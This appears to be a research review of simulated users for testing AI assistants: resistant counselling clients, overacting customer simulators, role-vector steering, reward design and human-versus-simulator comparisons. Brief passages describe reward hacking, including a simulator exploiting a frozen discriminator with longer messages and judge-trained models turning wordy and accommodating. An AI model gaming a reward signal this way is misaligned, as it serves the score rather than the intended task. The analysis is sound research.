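For reinforcement learning, the model reasons in three steps before each reply. It considers which tendencies in the profile matter, then what the client is feeling at this moment, and then how the client will react. The fine-tuned model played 300 clients opposite SoulChat2.0, a counselling model, and wrote three candidate replies at every turn. The four counsellors scored each candidate from 0 to 5 on the three reasoning steps (r₁, r₂, r₃), on the reply (r₄), and on whether the reply carried out the decision (r₅). After rescaling the scores to run from −1 to 1, the researchers assigned these rewards:

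| Profile | Situation | Decision | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| r₁ | r₂ | r₃ + r₅ | r₄ + r₅ |

The match between decision and reply therefore counts twice. In an invented example, a counsellor advises an overworked client to ask a colleague for help. In two candidate responses, the simulated client decides on defensive resistance, and both responses score 0.6 for each reasoning step and 0.2 for the reply. If the reply is "You don't understand my situation", it fits the decision (r₅ = 1) and the rewards total 4.0. If the reply is "Good idea, I'll ask her", it contradicts the decision (r₅ = −1) and the total is zero. This penalises a model that decides to resist but then writes an agreeable reply.

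The training method is a version of GRPO that reuses the scored candidates instead of generating new ones. Each reasoning step also gets credit for the steps after it, so a diagnosis that leads to a poor reply becomes less likely too.

A model wrote the motives, and outside experts found them convincing. This is a weaker basis than MIMESIS has for its private thoughts, which come partly from people's reports about their own messages.

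### Does ResistClient resist at the right moments?

To test timing, Liu and colleagues replayed 100 conversations from their dataset with the counsellor's turns fixed and had each simulator write the client's turns. *Precision* is the share of a simulator's resistance that was appropriate. *Recall* is the share of moments calling for resistance at which the simulator resisted. *Trigger frequency* is the share of all client turns that were resistant.

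| Simulator | Precision | Recall | Trigger frequency | Resists when cooperation fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 36.5% | 48.5% | 45.1% | 43% |
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 59.3% | 62.9% | 35.9% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 63.5% | 73.9% | 39.4% | 22% |
| ResistClient | 70.4% | 79.0% | 38.0% | 17% |

The paper doesn't report the last column, but it can be calculated from the other three. Precision times trigger frequency, divided by recall, gives the share of turns that called for resistance, which is 34% for every simulator in the table. False alarms are the turns where the simulator resisted when it shouldn't have.

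The prompted Qwen model resisted in 49% of the moments that called for resistance and 43% of those that didn't, so its resistance depended little on what the counsellor said. This resembles the stance gap that Huang found in GPT-6 Luna. The model's main problem was timing, not the over-compliance that Liu and colleagues blame, because it resisted more often than clients did in the reference conversations. ResistClient's two rates are 62 percentage points apart, although it still resists slightly too often overall (38% of turns compared with 34%).

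Fine-tuning produced most of the improvement. It raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 41.7 to 68.3, and reinforcement learning added another 6.1 points. Reinforcement learning accounted for a larger share of the gain in counsellors' ratings of whether the resistance suited the context, about a third of the rise from 1.04 to 1.58. GPT-5.1 received a rating of 1.35. The paper gives the maximum rating as 3 in its body but 2 in its appendix, so it is unclear how good 1.58 is.

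The comparison with GPT-5.1 is biased towards ResistClient, which was trained on the same kind of DeepSeek labels that serve as the correct answers. The paper also doesn't mention keeping the 100 test conversations out of training. The counsellors' ratings are only a partly independent check, because the same four people had verified the labels and scored the rewards.

### Full sessions with ResistClient

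In another comparison, simulators held whole sessions with SoulChat2.0, and the counsellors chatted with each simulator before rating its realism from 0 to 3. ResistClient and ConsistentMI, an older simulator that the researchers set to be unreceptive, resisted about equally often, cooperating in 60.8% and 62.3% of their replies. But ResistClient scored 2.39 for realism and ConsistentMI scored 2.01. Liu and colleagues attribute the difference to ConsistentMI's repetitive reactions. If they are right, matching how often people resist isn't enough to make a simulated client convincing.

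In one session, ResistClient's resistance comes and goes as it plays an exhausted woman who grew up believing that strong people manage alone. When the counsellor, SoulChat2.0, suggests asking others for help, she replies that it may not understand her situation. The counsellor tries to redefine strength, and she becomes distressed. Once it acknowledges how hard she works, she opens up. She then steers away from a suggestion to confront the people causing her stress, but when the counsellor drops the idea, she mentions that time with her daughter helps. Each training session had only one main episode of resistance, so her return to resistance after opening up goes somewhat beyond the pattern in the data.

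Liu and colleagues also had eight models counsel 100 simulated clients. ResistClient resisted in 38% to 52% of its turns, depending on the counsellor. MeChat, a counselling model, provoked the most resistance, and its sessions lasted 43 turns on average. SoulChat2.0 got the best rating for handling resistance (2.14 out of 3, compared with 2.04 for GPT-5.1 and 1.61 for MeChat), though it had also counselled ResistClient when the researchers collected the training scores.

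The researchers conclude that counselling models often provoke resistance and need training to manage it. But ResistClient also resisted in 38% of turns when the counsellor's lines came from the recorded sessions. Those fixed lines couldn't adapt to the simulated client, which may have raised the figure. Even so, a rate near 40% isn't evidence that a model counsels badly unless a skilled human counsellor gets a lower rate from the same client.

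### CARS: resistance that depends on the counsellor

Qin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *When Clients Stop Following*, complain that simulated clients who start out resistant often turn compliant within a few turns, which makes any counsellor look effective. Their simulator, CARS, follows a detailed prompt built on a diagram from cognitive behavioural therapy. The diagram links a person's core beliefs to the rules they live by and to the thoughts that come to them automatically. At each turn the simulator goes through these steps:

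1. It identifies the topic the counsellor has raised.
2. It checks whether the topic activates one of the client's negative beliefs, such as "if I try something difficult, I will fail".
3. If so, it decides whether the counsellor's approach confirms or contradicts that belief. Confirmation makes the client defensive or evasive, while contradiction sets the belief aside.
4. It updates an emotion score between 0 and 100 and writes a reply to match.

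The client cooperates if no belief is active, and ends the conversation if the emotion score falls very low. The score therefore works like a refusal budget, and a good counsellor can repair earlier damage by raising it, as with a disclosure gate.

In one session, the counsellor asks the client to put a number on how much a thought has affected their work. The client objects because it sounds like the output targets at the lab. The counsellor drops the number and asks about the past week, and the client describes being stuck on the conclusion of a document while a colleague publishes another paper. The objection was a clue to what was bothering the client, and a more compliant simulated client would have given a number and moved on.

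Four experts in cognitive behavioural therapy rated 120 CARS dialogues run on four language models. On a scale from 1 to 5, average ratings for each model ranged from 3.37 to 4.05 for how well the resistance matched its intended type, and from 3.61 to 4.16 for suitable timing. The experts agreed with 74% to 81% of the simulator's predictions about whether the client's emotion would rise, fall or stay the same. These ratings are fairly good, but the experts didn't rate any other simulator or any real clients, so the study can't show that CARS is better than a simple instruction to resist.

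The amount of resistance clearly depends on the counsellor. The same 30 client profiles resisted in 8% of turns with Gemini 3.1 and 67% with MeChat. Three counselling models also faced ResistClient:

| Counsellor | Resistant turns with ResistClient | Resistant turns with CARS |
|---|---|---|
| SoulChat2.0 | 39% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40% | 43% |
| MeChat | 52% | 67% |

Both simulators rank the counsellors in the same order, but the gaps between counsellors differ. SoulChat2.0 and DeepSeek are nearly tied in one column, while DeepSeek provokes almost twice as much resistance as SoulChat2.0 in the other. The two studies also counted resistance differently, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

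A low rate of resistance is ambiguous, since a counsellor can reduce resistance by handling it well or by avoiding painful subjects. Qin and colleagues describe GPT-5.4's 26% as low and a sign of avoidance, but they describe the 23% of STREAMS-RL, a counsellor they trained themselves, as moderate and a sign of real engagement. They may be right, as GPT-5.4's replies relied heavily on safe explanations of psychology. But that evidence comes from reading what the counsellors did. If we judged avoidance by the rates alone, STREAMS-RL would seem more avoidant than GPT-5.4.

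### What expert ratings can show

Qin and colleagues argue that model judges overrate counsellors who avoid resistance, and that their experts' ratings contradict the model judge's. But the experts rated only six counsellors, none of which was an ordinary general-purpose model working alone. Among those six, the counsellor the experts rated highest also received the judge's highest score on four of its five measures of counselling.

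*PatientAct* (Sabour, Ng and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence against using models as judges. Its prompted client reveals more as its trust in the therapist grows. Ten people with a background in psychology rated 80 conversations without knowing which simulator had produced them. They gave PatientAct's resistance 3.82 out of 5 for authenticity, compared with 3.02 to 3.15 for three older simulators. GPT-5.4, using the same guidelines, rated the resistance of one of the older simulators above PatientAct's, and its scores correlated only weakly with the human scores (0.22).

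Sabour and colleagues then removed the steps in which the simulator chooses an emotional reaction and a behaviour before it writes. The human rating for resistance fell to 2.98, but the judge's rating rose from 3.25 to 3.45. A developer who trusted the judge would have discarded a component that people with relevant training found valuable.

People with that training don't always agree either. Agreement about resistance within the PatientAct panel was only moderate (0.43). And the PatientAct and ResistClient panels ranked the same three older simulators in opposite orders for realism:

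| Older simulator | ResistClient panel (0–3) | PatientAct panel (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient-Ψ | 1.87 | 3.52 |
| AnnaAgent | 1.95 | 3.37 |
| ConsistentMI | 2.01 | 2.83 |

The differences in the ResistClient panel's scores are small and may be due to chance. The studies also used different languages and therapist models, and Liu and colleagues had set ConsistentMI to be unreceptive. Still, a good rating clearly applies to a simulator in a particular set-up and may not carry over to another.

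It also matters whether experts interview the simulator themselves or read transcripts. In *SimAI* (Li, Narang and colleagues, 2026), 30 mental-health professionals and trainees interviewed simulated patients and gave the trained SimAI simulator the highest average ratings for authenticity and realistic help-seeking. Interviewers can press a simulated patient on a sensitive subject and see how it reacts, instead of judging only the reactions that another counsellor happened to provoke.

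### How often real clients resist

An expert can recognise a reply that no client would give, but can't tell from a plausible reply how many clients would give it. For example, before reinforcement learning, *TRACER*'s simulated customers sounded fairly natural but refused far too often. The same limit applies to the clinicians' judgments of SAFE-Teen's simulated teenagers.

In *RECAP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), trained annotators labelled 23,930 messages from real clients in Chinese text-based counselling and found resistance in 10,398 of them (43%). The labelled messages come from a collection of 93,121, so 43% is the overall rate only if they are typical. If every unlabelled message were cooperative, the rate would be 11%. ResistClient's 38% is compatible with these figures, but so are much lower and higher rates.

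Flat disagreement with the counsellor's suggestion or unwillingness to try it made up 20% of the resistant messages from real clients, while controlling resistance, the nearest of ResistClient's five types, made up 3% of the resistance in its data. Minimal replies such as "Okay..." made up 10% of real resistance, while compliant resistance, a somewhat broader category, made up 38% in ResistClient's data. The categories don't match exactly, and the choice of which messages to label could have distorted the real shares. But both sets of data are Chinese, so culture doesn't explain the difference. DeepSeek may have written clients who resist too politely, with too few who openly hold their ground.

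The labelled messages could also help measure the level gap and the stance gap directly for therapy clients, which neither the ResistClient study nor the CARS study does. Li, Chen and colleagues used the messages to train a classifier that separates resistance from cooperation with an F1 score of 91%. Without such training, GPT-4o found only 63% of the resistant messages. A researcher could repeat Huang's comparison on real counselling sessions, with this classifier as the judge.

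## How tuned persistence turns into exaggerated hostility

ResistClient and CARS tie a client's resistance to something the counsellor has just done. Many tests give the simulated user a cruder instruction, such as to be angry or insistent, without specifying how strongly, and some models greatly exaggerate the behaviour.

### When an instruction becomes a performance

*RealUserSim* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *directive amplification* for a simulator's tendency to take a behavioural instruction to an unnatural extreme. The study used τ-bench, where many scenarios mix the customer's task with directions about mood and manner. GPT-4o removed directions such as "be insistent" and kept task details such as "full refund to your PayPal account". Six models then played the customer with and without the directions, always with the same GPT-4.1 agent.

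One direction described the customer as extremely distraught. Llama 3 70B wrote stage directions in which the customer sobbed and choked back tears, while GPT-4o just had the customer mention being really upset. The counts differ as much as the examples:

| Model playing the customer | Measure | With directions | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | Acted-out emotions, such as sobbing | 8.6% | 0.9% |
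| gpt-oss-20b | Acted-out emotions | 19.4% | 10.9% |
| GPT-5 mini | Frustration words | 16.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | Average message length | 1,218 characters | 514 characters |
| GPT-4o | Frustration words | 1.2% | 0.9% |

The simulated customer therefore behaves differently in the same scenario depending on which model plays the part, so scores from different simulators aren't comparable. These models are fairly old, and newer ones may overact less or in other ways.

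Removing the directions also raised the agent's average success on retail tasks from 61.4% to 68.4%, though it made no difference on airline tasks. Zhu and colleagues conclude that handwritten directions create artificial difficulty. But the largest gain, from 60.5% to 77.2%, came with GPT-4o, which had hardly overacted. With GPT-5 mini, whose frustration words had increased eightfold, success rose by less than two points. So exaggerated anger probably explains little of the difficulty. The directions also told customers to insist on things, so removing them may have made the tasks easier partly by removing legitimate persistence.

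Another test of customer-service agents, *ECom-Bench* (2025), varied anger, patience and clarity separately. With a calm, patient and clear customer, the agent succeeded 58.3% of the time. Making the customer angry lowered this only to 55.0%, whereas low patience lowered it to 48.1% and vague language to 45.0%. The experiment used 20 tasks, so the effect of anger was less than one task and could easily be chance. Still, developers who make a simulated user angrier to make a test harder may make it less realistic while barely increasing its difficulty.

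Models may default to anger because self-interest is harder for them to write. *Too Good to be Bad* (Yi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) had language models play 800 fictional characters, from moral paragons to villains, while other models deducted points for anything out of character. A flawless performance would score about 5. Average scores fell from 3.21 for the paragons to 2.62 for the villains, with the biggest drop, from 3.14 to 2.71, between flawed but decent characters and egoists, who put their own interests first. The models often replaced scheming with superficial aggression. A customer who calmly keeps asking for a refund is not a villain, but does put their own interests ahead of the other party's convenience. If models struggle to portray that, they could easily turn an instruction to "be persistent" into shouting. Nobody seems to have tested directly whether the problem carries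 over from fiction to customer service.

### Real customers get angry too

Hostility can be realistic. In customer-service tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that people used more accusatory language than the models simulating them, with remarks such as "This is ridiculous". The models more often changed strategy, for example by offering an email address when another detail hadn't worked. *Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (2026) compares real and simulated online shoppers and finds the real ones more direct and emotional, especially about failed deliveries. It calls the simulators' excessive politeness a "Utopian Tendency".

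A developer who starts from a simulator like that has good reason to ask for more friction, but it is hard to know how much, because the right correction depends on the model. In Huang's comparison, Claude Sonnet 5.5 already disputed half of the challenges, while people disputed about a fifth, so telling it to push back more would be a mistake.

### Profiles taken from real conversations

To avoid exaggerated hostility, *RealUserSim* replaces adjectives such as "angry" with habits observed in a particular person. GPT-4o read WildChat conversations from 7,311 users and wrote usable profiles for 7,275 of them. Each profile has up to 15 commands, most with examples from the person's own messages. One command is to ask for more options when unsatisfied, with the user's "share 10 more" as an example. The example shows how forceful the user was, and without it a model could turn the same command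 into a tirade.

To test the profiles, the researchers had GPT-4o replay 600 real conversations, once with only the user's goal and once with the profile added. A judge then compared each replay with the original on five points and decided whether they matched:

| What the judge compared | Goal only | With profile |
|---|---|---|
| Personality, emotion and patience | 7.2% | 39.0% |
| Language and typing habits | 6.2% | 26.2% |
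| Technical knowledge | 93.3% | 93.2% |
| How the user shares information | 7.7% | 36.0% |
| Pacing and how the conversation ends | 6.5% | 32.0% |
| Average | 24.2% | 45.3% |

Technical knowledge matched almost every time with or without a profile, which raises both averages. On the other four points, the match rate rose from about 7% without a profile to 33% with one, a large improvement that still left two thirds of the comparisons failing. GPT-4o was the simulator, the assistant and the judge, so its blind spots could affect every step.

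The evidence that the examples prevent caricature is indirect. To keep answers from leaking into the test, the researchers removed any example that came from the conversation being replayed, which left 150 of the 600 profiles with commands alone. Typing habits matched 17% of the time in the travel conversations, where 41% of users had lost all their examples, and 30% of the time in the business conversations, where 24% had. The topics differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive. The profiles also come from the version of WildChat without toxic conversations, which probably leaves out many of the angriest users.

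A profile can also weaken persistence. The researchers added randomly chosen profiles to τ-bench customers. In one scenario, the customer was supposed to insist on a refund five times and then give up without cancelling the booking, but the customer had a hesitant writer's profile and agreed to cancel on the first attempt. The prompt gave the profile the highest priority, and the customer's manner of speaking overrode the goal. In another case, a customer with an all-capitals profile demanded a refund so abruptly that the agent mistook the demand for a cancellation request.

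Across the six models, the profiles lowered average success by 3.2 points on airline tasks and 3.5 on retail tasks, compared with the versions without directions. These effects are smaller than the variation from assigning different random profiles to the same tasks, which changed a model's result by an average of 8.0 points on airline tasks and 5.9 on retail tasks.

### Pushing a model towards the user role

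Overshoot doesn't require a badly worded prompt. Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, produced it by changing a model's internal state directly. Their method has four steps:

1. The model reads 720 real conversations with chatbots and writes two reflections on each, one from the user's point of view and one from the assistant's.
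2. The researchers record the model's *activations*, the internal numbers it computes at a chosen layer, as it begins each reflection.
3. They subtract the assistant activations from the user activations and average the differences. Because both reflections concern the same conversation, its topic largely cancels out. What remains is a direction, the *user role vector*.
4. While the model plays a user, they add a push in that direction to its activations.

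If *h* is the model's state and *v* the vector, the new state is

h′ = h + α ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖.

At α = 0.3, the push is 30% as long as the state. This push makes the model write shorter, more casual requests, much like those people write.

The researchers then had Qwen 3.5 9B play a confused student in maths tutoring sessions and compared its messages with those of real users. The table shows the percentage of messages containing each behaviour, as labelled by another model:

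| Behaviour | Real users | No push | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt | 33.7% | 39.4% | 45.7% | 57.2% |
| Mistakes | 9.7% | 12.7% | 16.8% | 24.7% |
| Clarification questions | 37.1% | 75.1% | 77.3% | 73.2% |
| Misunderstandings | 21.5% | 3.6% | 7.5% | 18.9% |

The strongest push clearly exaggerates doubt and mistakes, but it brings misunderstandings close to the real rate. It doesn't explain the excess of questions, because the simulated student asked twice as many as real users before any push. Jeong and colleagues report an average overshoot of 17.9 points, but that average is already about 7 points without a push, mostly because of the questions. No single value of α suits all four behaviours, since the value that nearly corrects misunderstandings makes doubt far too common.

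Using the vector to make the model's activations more user-like also made the simulated user readier to leave, but not much better at judging when. Jeong and colleagues showed the model 735 eight-turn WildChat conversations and asked after every turn whether the user would now leave. Without a push, the model predicted an exit before the last turn in 48.4% of conversations. At α = 0.3 this rose to 66.8%, and in about 15% of conversations the predicted exit came after the first turn. Every real user in this set stayed for all eight turns, so each early exit was an error, and the model named the correct turn at most 5.9% of the time. The researchers nevertheless regard a moderate push as recovering realistic disengagement.

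Strong steering also made different users more alike. When the prompt described a particular user's habits, a judge most often ranked the unsteered version as expressing them most distinctly and the version at α = 0.3 least distinctly. A detailed profile was far more effective than steering. On a five-point scale of similarity to the real user, steering without a profile raised the score from 2.61 to 2.73, while a profile combined with step-by-step reasoning reached 3.43. These results suggest why one general "act more like a user" control is hard to set, though the experiments don't measure hostility or refusals.

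### Why rewards overshoot: an illustration

Reinforcement learning can exaggerate persistence even when nobody asks for an extreme. Suppose that after a certain refusal, real users try again with probability *q\**, and the simulator does so with probability *q*. If developers award one point per retry, the expected reward after each refusal is simply

R(q) = q,

which is highest at *q* = 1. The best policy is to retry every time, whatever real users do, because *q\** doesn't appear in the reward.

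Now suppose the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the simulator gave to whatever the real user did. A real user retries with probability *q\** and stops with probability 1 − *q\**, so the expected score is

S(q) = q* ln q + (1 − q*) ln(1 − q).

Its slope is

q*/q − (1 − q*)/(1 − q),

which is positive when *q* is below *q\** and negative when it is above. The best policy is therefore *q* = *q\**, the real rate. With *q\** = 0.2, the two rewards compare as follows:

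| Simulator's retry rate | Point per retry | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.54 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | −1.86 |

Mixing the two rewards doesn't remove the problem. If developers add one point per retry to the log score, meaning to counteract an agreeable model, the retry rate that maximizes the reward becomes the square root of *q\**, which is 0.45 instead of 0.2.

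A simulator that already retries too often also becomes hostile if the judge recognises angry persistence more easily than calm persistence. If a judge awards the point for 95% of furious retries but only 60% of polite ones, the simulator scores highest by retrying every time and always furiously, even though anger itself was never rewarded. Separate scores for naturalness and timing, like those in MIMESIS, counteract this only if the simulator loses more points on them than it gains from the anger.

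Gul and colleagues' simulator exploited a frozen discriminator by writing longer messages. A frozen discriminator can also stop a simulator from persisting at all. If 20% of real users retried and 40% of the simulated users in the discriminator's training data did, then in an equal mix of the two, a retry has a 0.2/0.6 = 33% chance of coming from a real user, while an exit has a 0.8/1.4 = 57% chance. A simulator that maximizes the discriminator's score therefore never persists.

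### Does the log score work in practice?

*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (Gandhi, Bhatia and Goodman, 2026) compared the two kinds of reward by training a small model to predict the next line in everyday written dialogues. The reward was either a judge's rating of how similar the prediction was to the real line or the log-probability the model assigned to the real line.

| Training | Average log-probability of the real line |
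|---|---|
| None | −3.56 |
| Judge's reward | −4.4 |
| Judge's reward, with reasoning before each reply | −10.2 |
| Fine-tuning on real lines | −1.72 |
| Log-probability reward, with reasoning | −1.24 |

The judge's scores rose throughout training while the model got worse at predicting people. In a blind comparison with real lines, the judge-trained models never won, the model trained on log-probability with reasoning won 49.75% of the time, and the fine-tuned model won 47.25%. The comparison used only 100 samples and two annotators, so the difference between the last two means little, but the results clearly show that the judge's reward failed.

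The judge-trained models failed by being wordy and overly accommodating, not hostile. Training exaggerates whatever traits the judge scores highly, so a judge that gave high scores to visible conflict would presumably produce exaggerated hostility instead.

*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* reports, by contrast, that log-probability training did worse than two judge-based rewards. Its version omitted an extra fine-tuning term from the original method and used a different model and different data, and any of these changes could have affected the result. The derivation identifies the best policy but doesn't show that training will find it. It also assumes that developers sample the simulator's actions from the learned probabilities. If they always take the most likely action instead, a simulator that has correctly learned *q* = 0.2 will never retry.

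### Searching for realistic personas

Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, keep the simulator's weights fixed and search for better instructions. Their method, Persona Policies, evolves a program that writes personas. The customer's task, facts and criteria for success stay the same, and only the manner of communicating changes:

1. The program writes several personas for a task, and a simulator plays each one in a conversation with an agent.
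2. Software reduces each user's messages to 19 numbers, including message length, politeness, and the rates of pushback, accusations and emotional words.
3. A classifier estimates from these numbers how likely the user is to be human.
4. A *coverage* score measures whether the personas as a group lie close to real users and spread across their whole range.
5. A language model reads the scores and some of the best and worst conversations, then edits the program, and the cycle repeats.

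The coverage score helps prevent caricature because it falls when every persona is furious and the personas bunch together, far from most real users. It also makes personas less likely to exploit weaknesses in the classifier, which developers trained only once.

The search began with four traits (terseness, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity). When the researchers started from polite, forthcoming, trusting and patient users instead, the search ended with similar scores. This is good evidence that the friction came from the data rather than from the starting traits.

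The results for how users react to errors are the most relevant to hostility. The scores below show how close the simulated users' average rates of emotional language, accusations and changes of strategy are to people's, with 100 as a perfect match:

| Test | Default simulator | Personas from a single prompt | Evolved personas | Held-out people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail (Qwen3-Next) | 23.3 | 25.2 | 76.4 | 82.2 |
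| Airline and retail together (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 54.4 | 32.9 | 54.8 | 92.2 |
| Coding (GPT-5.4 mini) | 20.2 | 47.4 | 49.4 | 65.2 |
| WildChat (Qwen3-Next) | 15.9 | 15.3 | 44.2 | 65.5 |

In the second row, simply asking a model for varied personas made reactions to errors much less realistic, and the long search only brought their realism back to the default simulator's level. Separate searches on the airline and retail tasks did better, raising DeepSeek's scores from 45.4 to 65.2 on airline and from 42.8 to 60.1 on retail.

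In these customer-service tests, the default simulator expressed emotion at a rate of 0.100, compared with 0.008 for people and 0.012 for the evolved personas. It was also more than three times as polite as people, and its messages averaged 55 words, compared with nine for people. Long messages have room for both pleasantries and complaints, which may partly reconcile these results with Zhou and colleagues' finding that simulators show too little real frustration.

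In a blind test with 16 annotators and 87 retail conversations, people judged the evolved personas human 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real customers and 46.5% for the default simulator. The automatic score is less reliable than these human judgments. On WildChat, the classifier gave the evolved personas and real people nearly identical scores for seeming human (0.990 and 0.989), but the personas' average similarity across four kinds of behaviour was 49.7, compared with 81.4 for people.

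Chopra and colleagues also trained an agent partly on conversations with these personas and had 36 people use it. It completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for an agent trained only with the default simulator. The study had 239 chats in total, so if they were split about evenly, the gap could be due to chance.

The 19 numbers don't measure what the assistant had just done, so the search could match the level of pushback and still leave a stance gap, as could the reward for UserLM-2.0.

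### Measuring a whole population of users

*Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban et al., 2026) offers a way to distinguish behaviour that simulated users lack from behaviour they invent. A language model describes how the user behaved in each conversation, including how they made requests and responded to the assistant. Software then sorts the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour and calculates the share of real users and the share of simulated users in each.

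If *P* gives the real shares and *Q* the simulated ones, the two main measures are

forward gap = Σ P ln(P/Q)

backward gap = Σ Q ln(Q/P).

These are known as *Kullback–Leibler divergences*. The forward gap is large when the simulator rarely does something common among people, and the backward gap is large when it often does something rare among people. An invented example with three reactions to a refusal shows the difference:

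| | Leaves | Asks again calmly | Insults the assistant | Forward gap | Backward gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 70% | 25% | 5% | – | – |
| Agreeable simulator | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Hostile simulator | 20% | 20% | 60% | 0.81 | 1.20 |

The agreeable simulator mainly omits something real users do, while the hostile one's main error is adding behavior that is rare among them. A developer tuning a simulator to persist could track both numbers and stop when the backward gap starts to rise.

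Mehri and colleagues compared 24 simulators with 5,000 WildChat conversations about coding and 5,000 about writing. They summarised the two gaps in a symmetric measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, where zero means identical shares:

| Who plays the user | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Other real users with similar goals | 0.028 | 0.020 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
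| UserLM-8b | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, chosen at random | 0.226 | 0.459 |
| GPT-5.4 and UserLM-8b, chosen at random | 0.257 | 0.401 |

On coding tasks, even the best simulators are roughly nine times as far from real users as another group of real users is, and on writing tasks they are about twenty times as far. UserLM-8b has an advantage because its training data overlaps with the test. Choosing between two simulators at random for each conversation helped modestly when their behaviour differed in useful ways. For persistence, though, mixing a simulator that gives in too easily with one that is too hostile could make the average more realistic without producing a single believable user.

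When Gemini simulated users on coding tasks, the behaviour it invented was mostly excessive friendliness, thanks and formal greetings. It was fairly good at capturing people's habit of rejecting proposed solutions, but it missed their terse, authoritative messages. Simulated users may therefore lack bluntness more than opposition, in which case a developer who adds insults would be correcting the wrong thing. This analysis covers one model and ordinary requests, so it may not hold after refusals.

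### Telling hostility from persistence

No published test seems to separate the two directly, but transcripts offer four useful signs. The examples use the library patron who wants to renew a novel:

| Sign of caricature | What the hostile patron does | What a persistent patron might do | What to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insults without a changed request | Repeats the demand with a new insult each time | Mentions the sixty pages, or asks for a shorter extension | Share of hostile retries that add a reason, a detail or a compromise |
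| Anger before any refusal | Opens with a threat to complain | Asks for the renewal | Hostility in messages before the first refusal |
| No reaction to a good answer | Stays furious after getting the renewal | Thanks the chatbot or just leaves | Hostility after refusals minus hostility after satisfactory answers |
| No exits | Argues until the program stops the conversation | Eventually gives up | Share of users who leave after each refusal |

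Each count needs a human baseline, because real people sometimes do each of these things. Some resend a refused request unchanged, and others arrive angry because a delivery has already gone wrong. The last count also requires a simulator that can end the conversation and a time limit long enough for it to do so.

The most informative comparison is probably between a simulator's hostility after refusals and its hostility after good answers, since the difference works like a stance gap for hostility. As with pushback, telling a simulator to calm down might correct its average hostility but leave it nearly as hostile after a good answer as after a refusal.

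Abrupt mood changes also make simulated users seem less human. Annotators in Chen and colleagues' study cited emotional discontinuity and excessive cooperation among their reasons for judging simulated customers to be machines. But a mood change isn't a fault if something in the conversation caused it, such as a third refusal.

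## Whether tests with tuned simulators give the same results as tests with people

A test with a simulated user can give an assistant the wrong score even when the simulated user's messages are convincing. Developers can check for this by having people and simulated users attempt the same tasks with the same assistant. Most studies that make this comparison are about customer service, where the assistant either carries out a request or explains that company policy forbids it.

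### Simulated customers make the agent look better

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap*, Zhou and colleagues had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks from τ-bench. The agent was always GPT-5.2. It succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people, but its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%. A developer who relied on the simulator with the highest rate would have seen about two fifths fewer failures than with people (22.2% instead of 36.4%). The human figure comes from 495 conversations, so its uncertainty is roughly four points either way, much less than the 14-point gap.

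The study's four models fine-tuned to act like people, including UserLM-8b, all produced success rates below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following complicated instructions, since these models also scored poorly on most measures of behaviour.

An overall success rate can match the human one by luck, if a simulator makes hard tasks too hard and easy tasks too easy. The researchers therefore grouped tasks by difficulty and calculated an *expected calibration error*,

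ECE = Σ w |s − h|,

where *s* is the agent's success rate with simulated users in one group of tasks, *h* is its rate with people, and *w* is that group's share of the tasks. Zero means a perfect match in every group. Even separate batches of human participants differed by 0.081 on average.

Zhou and colleagues tried to fix GPT-5 mini's behaviour on 50 of the tasks with a prompt telling the simulated customer to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back, and show frustration after errors. The ECE rose from 0.18 to 0.29. Expressions of uncertainty overshot the human rate of 6% of messages, reaching 13%, while emotional language fell from the human rate of 1.3% to 0.7%. This was a small experiment with one model, but it shows that prompting a simulated customer to be more difficult can make a test less accurate.

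The human baseline has its own problems. Participants were playing a role, and GPT-5 screened their conversations, partly for whether they had made a reasonable effort to complete the task. Someone who gave up after the first refusal might have failed that check, so the remaining participants may be more persistent than ordinary customers.

τ-bench's measure of success, the final state of the database, is also narrow. Participants judged 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures to be successful. When the agent had correctly explained that policy ruled out a request, τ-bench recorded a success 81% of the time, although the customer hadn't got what they wanted. A simulator could reproduce the 63.6% exactly without reproducing how people react to being turned down.

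### Trained simulators come closer

Phan and colleagues ran the same test with GPT-5.5 as the agent and compared prompted models with trained simulators, including their own, MIMESIS:

| Who plays the customer | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|
| People | 63.6% |
| Three frontier models, prompted | 82.4% to 84.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, without simulator training | 48.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without simulator training | 47.6% |
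| Trained simulators | At most 10.3 points from the human rate |

The larger MIMESIS model had an ECE of 0.069, compared with 0.188 for GPT-5.5 as the customer and 0.208 for Claude Opus 5. On this measure, the larger MIMESIS model was about as close to people as one batch of people was to another. The smaller MIMESIS model had an ECE of 0.137, or 13.7 points. Its overall error was at most 10.3 points, so some of its errors on easier and harder tasks must cancel out in the overall figure.

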